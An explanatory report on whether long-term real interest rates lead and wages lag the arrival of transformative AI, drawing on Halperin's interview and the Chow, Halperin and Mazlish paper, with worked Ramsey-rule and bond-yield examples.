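# Leading and Lagging Economic Indicators of Transformative AI: Wages and Interest Rates

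## What leading and lagging indicators are, and what they are meant to predict

Economists use leading and lagging indicators to judge where an economy is going. A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the event forecasters want to predict, while a lagging indicator changes only after the event has begun. In the early 2020s some economists began to apply this idea to transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two of the signals they debate are long-term interest rates and wages.

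Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said that high interest rates would be a leading indicator of transformative AI, because "interest rates reflect expectations about future growth, not current growth". He said wages would lag, since they would fall only once the technology existed. He was speaking in *Basil Halperin*, an interview that the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin released on their podcast *Justified Posteriors* on 9 February 2026.

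Fradkin accepted both parts of that answer but doubted that investors with enough money would come to believe in 30% growth before it was obvious from other statistics. He thought spending on data centres and power plants would come first, perhaps reaching 5% or 10% of GDP. Halperin replied that interest rates could still rise earlier, because capital takes time to build. He put the capital spending of the hyperscalers (the few technology companies that own the largest data-centre networks) at about 1% of US GDP in the previous year.

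Halperin looks for signs of AI in the bond market because he could find no good market in which people bet directly on when advanced AI will arrive. The best he knew of was a contract on the prediction market Kalshi about whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

### Leading, coincident and lagging

Someone who wants a new house gets a building permit before construction starts, and the house is finished months later, so permits lead construction spending. Moore (1983), in *Why the Leading Indicators Really Do Lead*, uses this example to argue that many leading indicators record decisions or commitments, which take time to have their effects. Coincident indicators, such as production and employment, rise and fall at roughly the same time as the economy as a whole. Moore also puts unemployment in this group. His lagging indicators include labour cost per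 unit of output and mortgage interest rates, whereas Halperin treats interest rates as a leading indicator.

The Conference Board is the business research group that publishes the main US indexes of these indicators. Its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* lists the average prime rate that banks charge as a lagging indicator and the spread between interest rates as a leading one. This doesn't contradict Halperin, because the prime rate lags recessions and recoveries, and he is talking about a different rate and a different event.

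Even within the ordinary business cycle, unemployment can be a leading or a lagging indicator depending on the event, so the label is incomplete unless the event is named. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, which explains how the National Bureau of Economic Research dates US recessions, reports that the unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% in December 2007, when economic activity peaked. Unemployment therefore led the start of that recession. But after activity reached its low point in March 1991, unemployment kept rising for another 15 months, so it lagged that recovery.

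Business-cycle forecasters also have a track record, which AI forecasters lack. The Conference Board's tests for an indicator include consistent timing over past cycles and an economic reason for that timing. Even indicators that pass give false alarms. An old rule of thumb treats three consecutive monthly falls in the leading index as a recession signal. Between 1959 and 1999, it gave four signals that the Conference Board counts as false, in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. Transformative AI has never happened, so nobody can check whether an indicator has predicted it with consistent timing. The case for interest rates as a leading indicator must rest on economic theory, on how rates have responded to smaller changes in expected growth, and on analogies with older technologies.

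The time scales also differ. According to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index May 2026* (2026), the index leads turning points in the business cycle by around seven months. The bonds in the AI debate have maturities of ten or thirty years.

### Five events to keep apart

"The arrival of transformative AI" runs together at least five things that could happen years apart.

| Event | What happens | Where it might show |
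|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Investors come to believe that the technology is on its way | Long-term real interest rates |
| Investment | Firms pay for chips, data centres and power supply | Capital spending, construction, electricity orders |
| Capability | A system exists that can do the work | Tests and demonstrations |
| Adoption | Businesses across the economy use it | Wages, hiring, the share of income that goes to workers |
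| Growth | Total output speeds up | GDP and productivity |

Halperin defines leading and lagging relative to when the AI capability arrives. Interest rates should rise beforehand, when people expect the technology, and wages should fall afterwards. Wages might also lead economic growth, since firms could replace workers, and pay could drop, some time before GDP rises sharply. Interest rates do not lead expectations, because bond prices can only reflect what traders already believe.

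Fradkin's objection is about the order of the first two rows. A company that builds a data centre must already expect something, so in one sense expectation always precedes investment. But the bond market reflects more than the beliefs of that company's managers. Halperin thinks of an asset price as something like an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. On that view expectation has no single date, and a few firms could be building data centres while the average has barely moved. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds in an economic model that changing beliefs could push interest rates up well before any technological breakthrough. That supports putting expectation ahead of capability, but leaves open whether the bond market reacts before or after companies start building.

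The five events can also repeat or happen out of order. AI companies build, reach a partial capability, sell it, and use the proceeds to build again.

Interest rates can also be high at the end of the sequence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve indicators updated monthly, gives two reasons why transformation should raise them. First, people who expect to be richer will want a better return before they agree to save, which is the anticipation Halperin has in mind. Second, an extra machine or data centre would produce more once growth is under way, so borrowers would compete for the money to build it. We therefore cannot tell from a high rate which stage the economy has reached. Halperin accepts this for extreme rates, saying he would conclude that transformative AI had already arrived if the real risk-free rate went above 15%.

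### How much change counts as transformative

In 2016, the writer Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI with at least as profound an impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Because that is hard to measure, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define it as AI that causes world GDP to grow by more than 30% a year. The figure follows an earlier definition of "explosive growth" as a roughly tenfold increase in the growth rate, and they ask readers to treat it as a rough approximation. They also consider "unaligned AI", which causes human extinction. In that case the rapid growth never comes, but they argue that expecting extinction would still raise interest rates, since people who expect to die have little reason to save.

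An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one that grows at the 30% threshold doubles in a little over two and a half years.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a blog post that carries the abstract of a later paper by Maresca, has a looser definition that falls between those two numbers: AI that can automate most human labour, with growth rising from 2% to 11%. An economy growing at 11% would double in under seven years. Most people would surely call that a second Industrial Revolution, though it is still far short of 30% growth. Two economists can therefore disagree about what interest rates should do because they have different futures in mind. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sets no growth threshold but requires a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time.

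Benzell at first thought Halperin's argument was wrong because he had partial automation in mind, with AI taking over 50%, 60% or 70% of jobs and cutting workers' share of national income from 60% to 20%. He believed the world's large pool of savings might absorb the new demand for capital before interest rates rose much. Halperin persuaded him that this scenario, though a big deal, was not the one in the paper.

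That answer preserves a narrower version of the interest-rate argument, but it also makes wages harder to interpret. If AI can do half of all jobs and then stops improving, wages might fall a long way without growth ever coming near 30%. Falling wages would then be good evidence that firms were automating work, but much weaker evidence that the economy was on its way to transformation.

### Interest rates and wages in numbers

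A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until the borrower repays. A bond that costs $95.24 today and repays $100 in a year has a yield of 5%. Analysts quote small changes in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point, so a move from 1.8% to 1.9% is ten basis points.

That 5% is a *nominal* rate, a return in dollars. If prices rise by 3% over the year, the lender can buy only about 2% more than before, and that 2% is the *real* rate. Real rates can be negative, as US long-term real rates were in 2021. Halperin compares lending to the government then to handing over $100 and getting back $99 after inflation.

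A lender's decision depends on expected inflation, which nobody observes directly. US Treasury inflation-protected securities, or TIPS, avoid this problem because the government raises the sum it owes in line with consumer prices. After 3% inflation, it owes $1,030 on a $1,000 bond. The yield on TIPS is therefore already a real rate. Chow and colleagues prefer inflation-linked bonds for this reason, but the bonds are fairly new, so the data go back only 20 or 30 years in most of the countries they study.

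Yields on bonds of different lengths imply a rate for the years in between, which economists call a forward rate. In the interview Halperin gave the US real rate as about 1.8% for ten years and 2.6% for thirty. If thirty years of lending earn 2.6% a year on average, and the first ten earn 1.8%, the last twenty have to earn about 3.0%:

(30 × 2.6 − 10 × 1.8) ÷ 20 = 3.0

This is useful for forecasting AI because a rate at a given horizon carries information about expected growth over that horizon, which is why Halperin wanted to look at the one-, five-, ten- and thirty-year rates together. Some of the 3.0% may be a term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for tying up their money for so long, rather than a forecast.

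A real wage is pay adjusted for inflation. If a worker's pay rises by 4% while prices rise by 3%, their real wage rises by about 1%. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. If a country earns $100 and workers receive $60 of it, the labour share is 60%.

Workers' total pay and the labour share of output can move in opposite directions. Suppose output doubles from $100 to $200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. Total pay rises by a third, from $60 to $80. In Benzell's scenario, where the share drops to 20%, output would have to triple to keep total pay at $60. Halperin's remark that wages will *fall* is therefore an assumption beyond the claim that they move late.

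### Leading the event and telling someone something new

An indicator can lead an event without adding to what a particular observer already knows. For example, towns issue building permits before houses are built, so permits lead construction. A builder who applied for a permit learns nothing when the town publishes the monthly figures, but a cement supplier might learn a good deal.

Hamilton and Perez-Quiros (1996), in *What Do the Leading Indicators Lead?*, found that the US leading index helped to predict output, both in hindsight and in a real-time exercise. Their better forecasts came from a simple formula that related output growth to the index's growth in the previous quarter and corrected for the gap between the levels of the two series.

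With AI, the answer depends heavily on what the observer already believes. In *AGI and the EMH*, an essay on AI and the efficient market hypothesis (the idea that prices already contain the available information), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, which they said meant either that transformative AI was a long way off or that markets were badly underestimating it. Someone with no view on AI has some reason to go with the market. An engineer who is confident that the technology is close can instead conclude that markets are wrong, and treat low rates as evidence only that investors disagree. Benzell similarly suggested in the interview that readers of Halperin's paper would be convinced before interest rates went up.

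Halperin bases his own forecast mostly on evidence other than interest rates, such as trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He uses rates as an outside "sanity check", chiefly on the very shortest timelines. He declined to turn a given rate into a probability when Benzell pressed him, but said that a one-percentage-point rise in long-term real rates would leave him "pretty surprised and interested".

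A lagging indicator can also be informative, because official announcements come even later. The NBER has taken between four and 21 months to announce turning points in the US economy. It didn't announce the December 2007 peak until December 2008, and by then anyone who followed the monthly unemployment figures had a fair idea that the economy was in trouble.

In its results of 1 July 2026, the Stanford lab rated output growth as neutral evidence of transformation, the ten-year TIPS yield as mild evidence and the share of income going to capital as strong evidence, but it saw nothing decisive overall. The capital share had already been drifting upward for years, and the lab compares recent values with a trend that it holds flat after 2010, so a long, steady rise gets a high score. Someone who already knew about the drift would therefore learn little from the strong rating.

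## Why expected transformation should raise real interest rates in advance

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect humanity to be extinct by then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish base their argument about AI and interest rates on this idea. They published it as an online post in January 2023, turned it into a paper that November, and posted a further version, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, in June 2026.

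The argument has five premises:

1. Transformative AI would either make people's consumption grow far faster or cause human extinction.
2. People who expect either outcome want to save less and borrow more now.
3. When people across the economy want to save less, real interest rates rise on loans that run past the date of the expected change.
4. Bond prices reflect the beliefs of well-informed investors.
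5. Long-term real interest rates are low.

If all five are true, transformative AI is unlikely within the life of the bonds, so anyone who expects it by then has to reject at least one of them.

The argument's evidence for low rates came from 2021 and 2022. In autumn 2021, the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. US long-term real rates have risen since then, but they are still far below the levels the argument predicts if transformation were certain.

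### The Ramsey rule

A medical student who expects a high salary can borrow against it because other people are willing to lend. But if everyone expects to be rich, they can't all borrow, because the economy can only produce so much this year. The interest rate has to rise until people are content to consume what there is. Economists call the formula for that rate the Ramsey rule. In a version that allows for extinction and uncertainty, it is:

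r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²v

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer consuming now to later), m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and v is the variance of that growth, a measure of its uncertainty. γ measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ = 1, becoming twice as rich halves that benefit.

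The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent today with a dollar lent for a year. Write u′(C) for the benefit of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes C. Lending the dollar costs u′(C₀) today. Next year it brings back eʳ dollars, but impatience and the risk of extinction reduce their value, and so does being richer. When people are content with their saving, the two sides are equal:

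u′(C₀) = eʳ × e^(−ρ−m) × E[u′(C₁)]

E stands for the average over possible futures. Economists often assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ) and that growth in the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with mean g and variance v. The average of u′(C₁)/u′(C₀) is then e^(−γg + ½γ²v). Taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula.

The last term is negative because people fear a bad year more than they welcome an equally good one. They save extra in case of trouble, and this precautionary saving lowers the interest rate. In ordinary times the effect is tiny. If growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points and γ = 1, precautionary saving lowers the rate by 0.02 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it lowers the rate by two points, or by eight if γ = 2.

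The right value of γ is uncertain. Chow and colleagues note that economists usually set its inverse between 0.2 and 2, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5. With impatience of 1% and growth of 30%, the real interest rate would be 16% if γ is 0.5 and 151% if γ is 5.

The 2023 post said that faster growth would raise rates under "every mainstream economic model". The paper makes a narrower claim, that growth raises rates if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to people. This holds in models where everyone is alike, models where people face personal risks they can't insure against, and models with overlapping generations. There are exceptions, for example if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours. Other economists have since built models in which AI lowers rates.

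### Why extinction has the same effect as prosperity

People who expect to be very rich in 2050, or who think they may be dead by then, place less value on a dollar received that year, so they want a higher return before lending a dollar now. In the formula, a 5% yearly risk of extinction adds five points to the interest rate, as do five extra points of growth when γ = 1. We therefore cannot infer from a high rate alone whether investors expect rapid growth or fear extinction.

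As extinction becomes more likely, the formula gives less weight to the futures in which humanity survives, and people respond by moving some of their spending forward. The fact that money is useful only in those futures is therefore not a reason to save more for them.

The argument that extinction risk raises interest rates applies only to catastrophes that kill everyone. After a war or a financial collapse, the survivors are poorer, so a bond that still pays is especially valuable to them. People who fear such a disaster may save more, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues accept this, but it leaves a gap in their first premise, because an AI catastrophe could ruin most people without killing them.

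The evidence cited for a link between life expectancy and saving comes mainly from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that economy-wide interest rates respond.

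There is less evidence on shared danger, and it is harder to interpret. The 2023 post describes a few studies in which people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. The later paper reports that US surveys from the Cold War showed the opposite, but that greater fear of nuclear war went with lower saving in a comparison of 19 countries.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a related argument in a February 2026 speech quoted in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). He said that AI could lead households to save less because they expected higher lifetime earnings, while businesses would want more capital to take advantage of the technology. Both would raise the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. But Barr's point about saving assumes that AI will raise wages,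 and workers who expected it to cut their pay would have a reason to save more.

### From a growth forecast to a bond yield

Suppose that impatience is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2%, and there is no extinction risk. Ignoring the variance term, the real interest rate is 1 + 2 = 3%. Now suppose everyone learns that growth will jump to 30% after year 10 and stay there. From then on the yearly rate will be 31%. The yield on a 30-year bond is the average over its life:

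(10 × 3 + 20 × 31) ÷ 30 = 21.7%

That would be exceptionally high, since real rates never went above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used for their post. The ten-year yield would still be 3%, however, because a ten-year bond pays out before growth changes. Only investors who look at longer bonds would see the signal early.

Other mechanisms could also move short-term rates. In Maresca's model, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

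So far we have treated the jump in growth as certain. If investors give it a probability of only 10%, the 30-year yield should be about 3.35%, lower than the figure of about 4.9% we would get by adding a tenth of the increase.

The reason is that investors average the bond's *value* across possible futures, and the yield follows from that. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 40.7 cents today if growth stays at 2%. If growth jumps, it is worth about 0.15 cents. With a 10% chance of the jump, the price is:

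0.9 × 40.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 36.6 cents

A price of 36.6 cents means a yield of 3.35%, with continuous compounding. The bond has lost about a tenth of its value, which is only a third of a percentage point a year over three decades.

Chow and colleagues wrote in their post that uncertainty about AI "does not change the core logic". That is true of the direction in which yields move, but in this example the yield rises by 0.35 points, less than a fifth of the rise that a simple average of the two yields would suggest.

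### The most that a probability can add

The same reasoning gives a ceiling. Let P₀ be today's price of a bond if there were no chance of transformation or extinction, and P₁ its value if one of them is coming. With probability p, the price is:

P = (1 − p)P₀ + pP₁

A bond can't be worth less than nothing, so P₁ is at least zero and P is at least (1 − p)P₀. In other words, a 10% chance of transformation can take no more than 10% off the price. Since the yield on a bond that pays once, after T years, is −ln(P)/T, the yield can rise by at most:

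−ln(1 − p)/T

This assumes that investors value the bond as before in the world without transformative AI.

| Probability within the bond's life | Most it can add to a 10-year yield | Most it can add to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

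A threat of immediate extinction would reach the ceiling, because extinction would make the bond worthless. In the worked example, a 10% chance of 30% growth comes within a fifth of a basis point of it. The ceiling also implies that if AI alone raised a 30-year yield by one percentage point, investors would have to think that transformation or extinction had at least a 26% chance.

Applying this to actual bonds requires an estimate of what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. If investors gave transformation a 50% chance within 30 years, AI could have added up to 2.3 points, so the yield without AI could have been as low as −0.7%. That isn't absurd, given that the ten-year real rate had been below −1% that March. If they gave it a 90% chance, the yield without AI could have been as low as −6.1%, which is much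 harder to believe if AI's true effect is anywhere near the upper bound. So the 30-year yield was decent evidence that investors were not close to certain of transformation, but it couldn't rule out that they thought it fairly likely.

Ten-year bonds allow a stronger conclusion about the near future. The US ten-year real rate also ended 2022 at 1.6%. In the worked example, a 50% chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 5 adds 4.7 points to the ten-year yield. If investors had believed this, the yield without AI would have had to be about −3.1%. This supports Chow and colleagues' firmest claim, that markets were "decisively rejecting the shortest possible timelines of 0-10 years". Their case against transformation in 20 or 30 years is weaker.

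Low yields may also reflect doubts about what AI will do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which Halperin co-wrote, found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would come. An investor who expects machines to outperform people at most tasks could still forecast 4% growth, and would then buy bonds much like someone who expected little from AI.

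Interest rates may also rise only modestly if investors expect fast growth but are very unsure of it. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, worked out how much growth could justify spending on that scale. In their model, expected growth came to about 7%, but it was so risky that the risk-free interest rate rose by only about half a percentage point.

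### Do real rates follow expected growth?

To calculate a real rate from an ordinary bond, many researchers have estimated expected inflation by extrapolating past inflation. In Chow and colleagues' example from September 2023, US inflation was 3.7% but professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so extrapolating would have put the real rate one percentage point too low.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that earlier studies, which found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates, used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both. Short-term rates are a poor test because central banks raise them to slow the economy, so high short-term rates can come just before weak growth. Chow and colleagues focus on long-term rates for this reason.

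Their simplest test uses inflation-linked bonds from the UK (since 1985), Canada (since 1991), Australia (since 1995) and the US (since 1999). They compared the real yield at the end of each year with the country's GDP growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years, although the Canadian and Australian data allowed only the 10-year comparison. Higher yields went with faster growth afterwards.

These charts contain less information than the number of dots suggests. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years, and the US data contain only two periods that don't overlap. The four economies also tend to speed up and slow down together. Chow and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that other things may have moved growth and interest rates at the same time. They calculated that the pattern would predict US growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, based on a yield of 1.6%, but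 said that this took the results "far too seriously".

They also used forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, for 89 countries over about 30 years. For each country, they took the ten-year nominal yield and subtracted the inflation that forecasters expected over the same period and, where they had one, an estimate of the government's default risk. For 14 countries, they could also use inflation-linked bonds.

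When forecasters raised their long-run growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and one point, depending on the measure and the time period. The average was 0.53. Changes over five years, which contain less short-term noise, gave 0.63 for inflation-linked bonds and 0.82 for survey-based rates when the growth forecasts were for consumption. All twelve estimates were positive. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates, so much else was also affecting rates.

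To keep crises from distorting the results, the main analysis excludes cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Including those cases does not change the direction of the results, and most remain statistically significant. Still, a jump from 2% to 30% growth is more than fifty times the half-point cutoff. The data show that real rates respond to small changes in expected growth, but assuming a proportional response to an enormous change is an extrapolation, as the 2023 post says.

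Halperin put the slope at "around one" in a 2026 interview that the economist Sumner quoted on his blog. Even with a slope of 0.53, 28 extra percentage points of growth would add about 15 points to interest rates, so which figure is used hardly matters for the main argument.

None of this proves that growth expectations *cause* interest rates to rise. Chow and colleagues planned to test that using news of important patents. Such news should make people expect faster growth, and if it arrives for reasons unrelated to the bond market, any later rise in real rates is more likely to be an effect of the news. They promise this evidence in the introduction to their November 2023 paper, but the section on patents has only a short description and the words "In progress", with no estimates. Andrews and Farboodi, describing the June 2026 version, mention only correlations across countries.

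### Why bonds are easier to read than shares

Chow and colleagues give four reasons not to look for signs of AI in the share prices of Nvidia or Alphabet, even though these seem a more natural place to look than interest rates.

Shares would become worthless if AI caused extinction, so hopes of a boom and fears of a catastrophe push their prices in opposite directions. AI companies might also fail to keep the profits from a boom, because a government could seize the technology or because they had promised to give profits away. In 2023, for example, OpenAI still capped its investors' returns. Investors would also have to choose which shares to buy, and the company that succeeds may not be listed on a stock exchange.

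The fourth reason is that growth affects share prices in two ways. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to work out what those profits are worth today. In a simple model without risk, where dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, a share costs 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. Put in the Ramsey rule, with no extinction risk, and this becomes:

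1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

If γ = 1, growth has no effect on the price-dividend ratio. With γ = 2 and impatience of 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 25 times. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. (One sentence in the 2023 paper reverses this condition, but the example after it is correct.) Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1, so they can't be sure whether good news about growth should raise or lower stock prices.

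A safe bond avoids most of these complications because its payment is fixed. A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently, but only the second can change the price of a safe bond. Andrews and Farboodi also choose safe bonds.

Land and commodities are an uncertain alternative. They could become very valuable if AI can replace workers but not copper or building plots. But nobody knows how far AI will reduce the need for them, and higher interest rates would lower their value too.

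### How well informed are bond investors?

The case for trusting bond prices is that mistakes cost investors money. Christensen and Rudebusch describe the usual assumption in finance that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to form an informed view quickly and trade on it. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that if the market was wrong about AI, investors could have made at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

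However, if prices reflect beliefs weighted by wealth, a confident minority may barely move them. If investors who own 5% of all wealth are certain that AI will transform the economy within 30 years, and everyone else thinks it impossible, the market's probability is 5% and the 30-year yield rises by less than 0.2 points. A group of very confident and quite rich people in Silicon Valley could hold this view for years without visibly affecting interest rates. On 31 March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why their growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

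Chow and colleagues use the same weighting to answer a different objection, that AI might enrich only a few people. They argue that if those few own most of the wealth, their wish to spend early will set interest rates. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Ordinary savers do not have to see the change coming, as long as financial investors do.

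The confident minority could try to move prices by betting more. An investor who expects yields to rise can borrow a 30-year bond, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less. If the yield rises by one point soon afterwards, the price of a bond with a single payment in 30 years falls by about 26%, giving the investor a large profit. But if other investors take a decade to change their minds, the bet costs money to maintain in the meantime, and a fund manager's clients may leave long before it pays. Waiting for AI itself is worse, because the profit would arrive when the investor was already rich or when everyone was dead. So the bet makes sense mainly for people who expect others to change their minds well before AI arrives, and there may not be enough of them to correct the price.

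Chow and colleagues suggest another way to profit: borrowing cheaply now and spending the money. They had in mind philanthropists, who could use it to pay for AI safety research. This doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind, but it requires a lender who will offer a low rate for decades, and few people or charities can borrow on the same terms as the US government.

Forecasters' records give some reason to doubt that investors have judged AI well. In October 2026, the AI writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If bond investors think more like superforecasters than like AI company leaders,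 yields may have been too low.

Long-run economic forecasts have changed much less than AI has. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that in a regular US survey, the median forecast of annual productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. With γ = 1, that extra half a point of growth raises the real interest rate by the same amount. It is not yet clear whether these forecasters are making the mistake that Todd found, because he scored short-term predictions about matters such as AI companies' revenue and test results. People who underestimate the next AI model could still be right that the economy will grow by 2% or 3% a year.

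Chow and colleagues treat efficient markets as a reasonable starting assumption, but their argument doesn't require investors to be right every time. They recommend using the argument as one model among several, alongside detailed forecasts of the technology.

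## When interest rates would stay flat or fall despite faster growth

Real interest rates might not rise even if bond investors correctly expect AI to speed up growth. Chow and colleagues accept that growth raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to savers in the future. That might not happen if most savers miss out on the growth, if they fear a disaster, or if AI creates goods worth saving for. Rates could also stay low because a scarce skill holds growth back, or because an ageing population saves more.

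### When bond buyers miss out on the gains

The Ramsey rule uses average growth across the economy. This works if everyone can borrow, lend and insure freely, because people who expect to be rich will borrow from people who don't until both groups expect their consumption to grow at the same rate. If they can't, the interest rate depends mostly on the people who most want to save, whose prospects may be much worse than average.

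Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted, models households that differ in this way. In the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%.

Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism as a shift of wealth. Good news about AI enriches households that own shares and other risky assets, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. A bond appeals to someone who lives on wages because it pays the same amount whether or not they lose their job to AI.

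The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Maresca's. Workers account for 60% of consumption and the owners of AI companies for the other 40%. Workers expect their consumption to fall by 1% next year and owners expect theirs to rise by 29%, so total consumption grows by 11%. With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 11 = 12% for the whole economy. For workers alone it gives 1 − 1 = 0%, which will be the actual rate if workers price bonds.

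But at that rate the owners would be eager to borrow, since by the same formula they would pay up to 30% for a loan. For the rate to stay that low, something has to keep them from borrowing. Lenders might refuse to accept uncertain future profits as security, or owners might fear that a rival will win. Workers also have to stay out of the stock market, even though shares in AI companies would partly insure them against losing their wages to AI. Many households own few shares today, but expecting AI to take their jobs would give them a strong reason to buy some.

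In an MIT Sloan article, Farboodi gave a simpler explanation for low yields, which is that total consumption may not grow at all if AI displaces workers. The Ramsey rule already predicts low rates in that case. Maresca's result is more surprising because it occurs while the economy is growing quickly.

Maresca finds that the yields on bonds of all maturities fall only slightly, even if firms adopt AI very fast. But a small change in yields could still be consistent with investors expecting large effects from AI, because the chance of higher interest rates can offset the chance of lower ones. In the earlier example of a 30-year bond, the yield was 3% without AI, and a 10% chance of 30% growth after year 10 raised it to 3.35%. If there is instead a 10% chance that interest rates drop to zero after year 10, the yield falls to 2.74%. If investors give each of these futures a 10% chance, the yield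 is 3.06%, almost the same as without AI, even though they see a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy.

### A scarce human skill

Benzell once worried that if people expected AI, they would save so little that interest rates would soar and the economy would run short of investment. But rates were falling around the world, so he began to look for ways that very good AI could go with low rates. He and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, published one answer in 2019. A later version, *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques, 2021), argues that most growth needs a scarce input that digital technology can't copy. If ordinary labour and capital are of little use without that input, making either one more productive lowers the price of that factor.

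A small example shows how. Let X be the work done by machines and ordinary labour, and G the amount of some rare human talent. Output is:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/X + 0.5/G)

At first X and G are both 1, so output is 1. Talented people earn half of it, and machines and ordinary workers together earn the other half. Then a new technology doubles what the same machines and ordinary workers can do, which raises X to 2 and output to 1.33. The talented people's income rises from 0.50 to 0.89, but the combined income of machines and ordinary workers falls from 0.50 to 0.44. Investors therefore earn less on each machine and have less reason to borrow to buy another.

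But output in this example can never exceed 2, however large X becomes. The shortage of talent that keeps returns low also ends growth, and without growth the Ramsey rule gives a low interest rate anyway. For an economy to keep growing by 30% a year, AI would have to replace the scarce talent or make it far more plentiful, which would remove this reason for low rates.

### Saving in case AI goes badly

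In the interview with Halperin, Fradkin was not convinced that investors would expect only riches or extinction. He said that saving more would be a natural response to so much uncertainty.

Whether he is right depends on the kind of uncertainty. Not knowing how much richer AI will make people can't push rates below where they would have been without AI. Chow and colleagues show that rates can fall that low only if AI makes people poorer in some futures.

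Futures in which consumption falls can hold interest rates down even if they aren't very likely. Take γ = 2 and impatience of 1%, so that steady growth of 2% gives an interest rate of about 5%. Now suppose there is an 89% chance that consumption rises by 30% next year and an 11% chance that it halves. Average growth is 21%, but the interest rate is only 4.4%. An extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so people will accept a low return on an asset that still pays in that future.

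Lasting uncertainty about growth affects long-term bond yields most, because an error in the growth rate compounds. Suppose again that γ = 2, and that people are unsure about the permanent growth rate, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This uncertainty lowers the one-year rate by less than 0.1 percentage points but the 30-year yield by 2.4 points. Halperin looks for signs of AI in long-term yields, which this uncertainty would lower most.

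PIMCO, a bond investment firm, thinks AI may lower real neutral rates in the medium term through precautionary saving and better expected government finances, even if it eventually raises growth. Risk also plays a large role in Wachter and Wachter's model, in which the equity premium rises by about three percentage points. However, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that changes in uncertainty about consumption explain little of the movement in bond yields when companies released new AI models.

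### Ageing and the pool of savings

Benzell's other reason to expect low rates was the world's large pool of savings. In 2021 a growing Asian middle class was saving for retirement, and safe assets were scarce.

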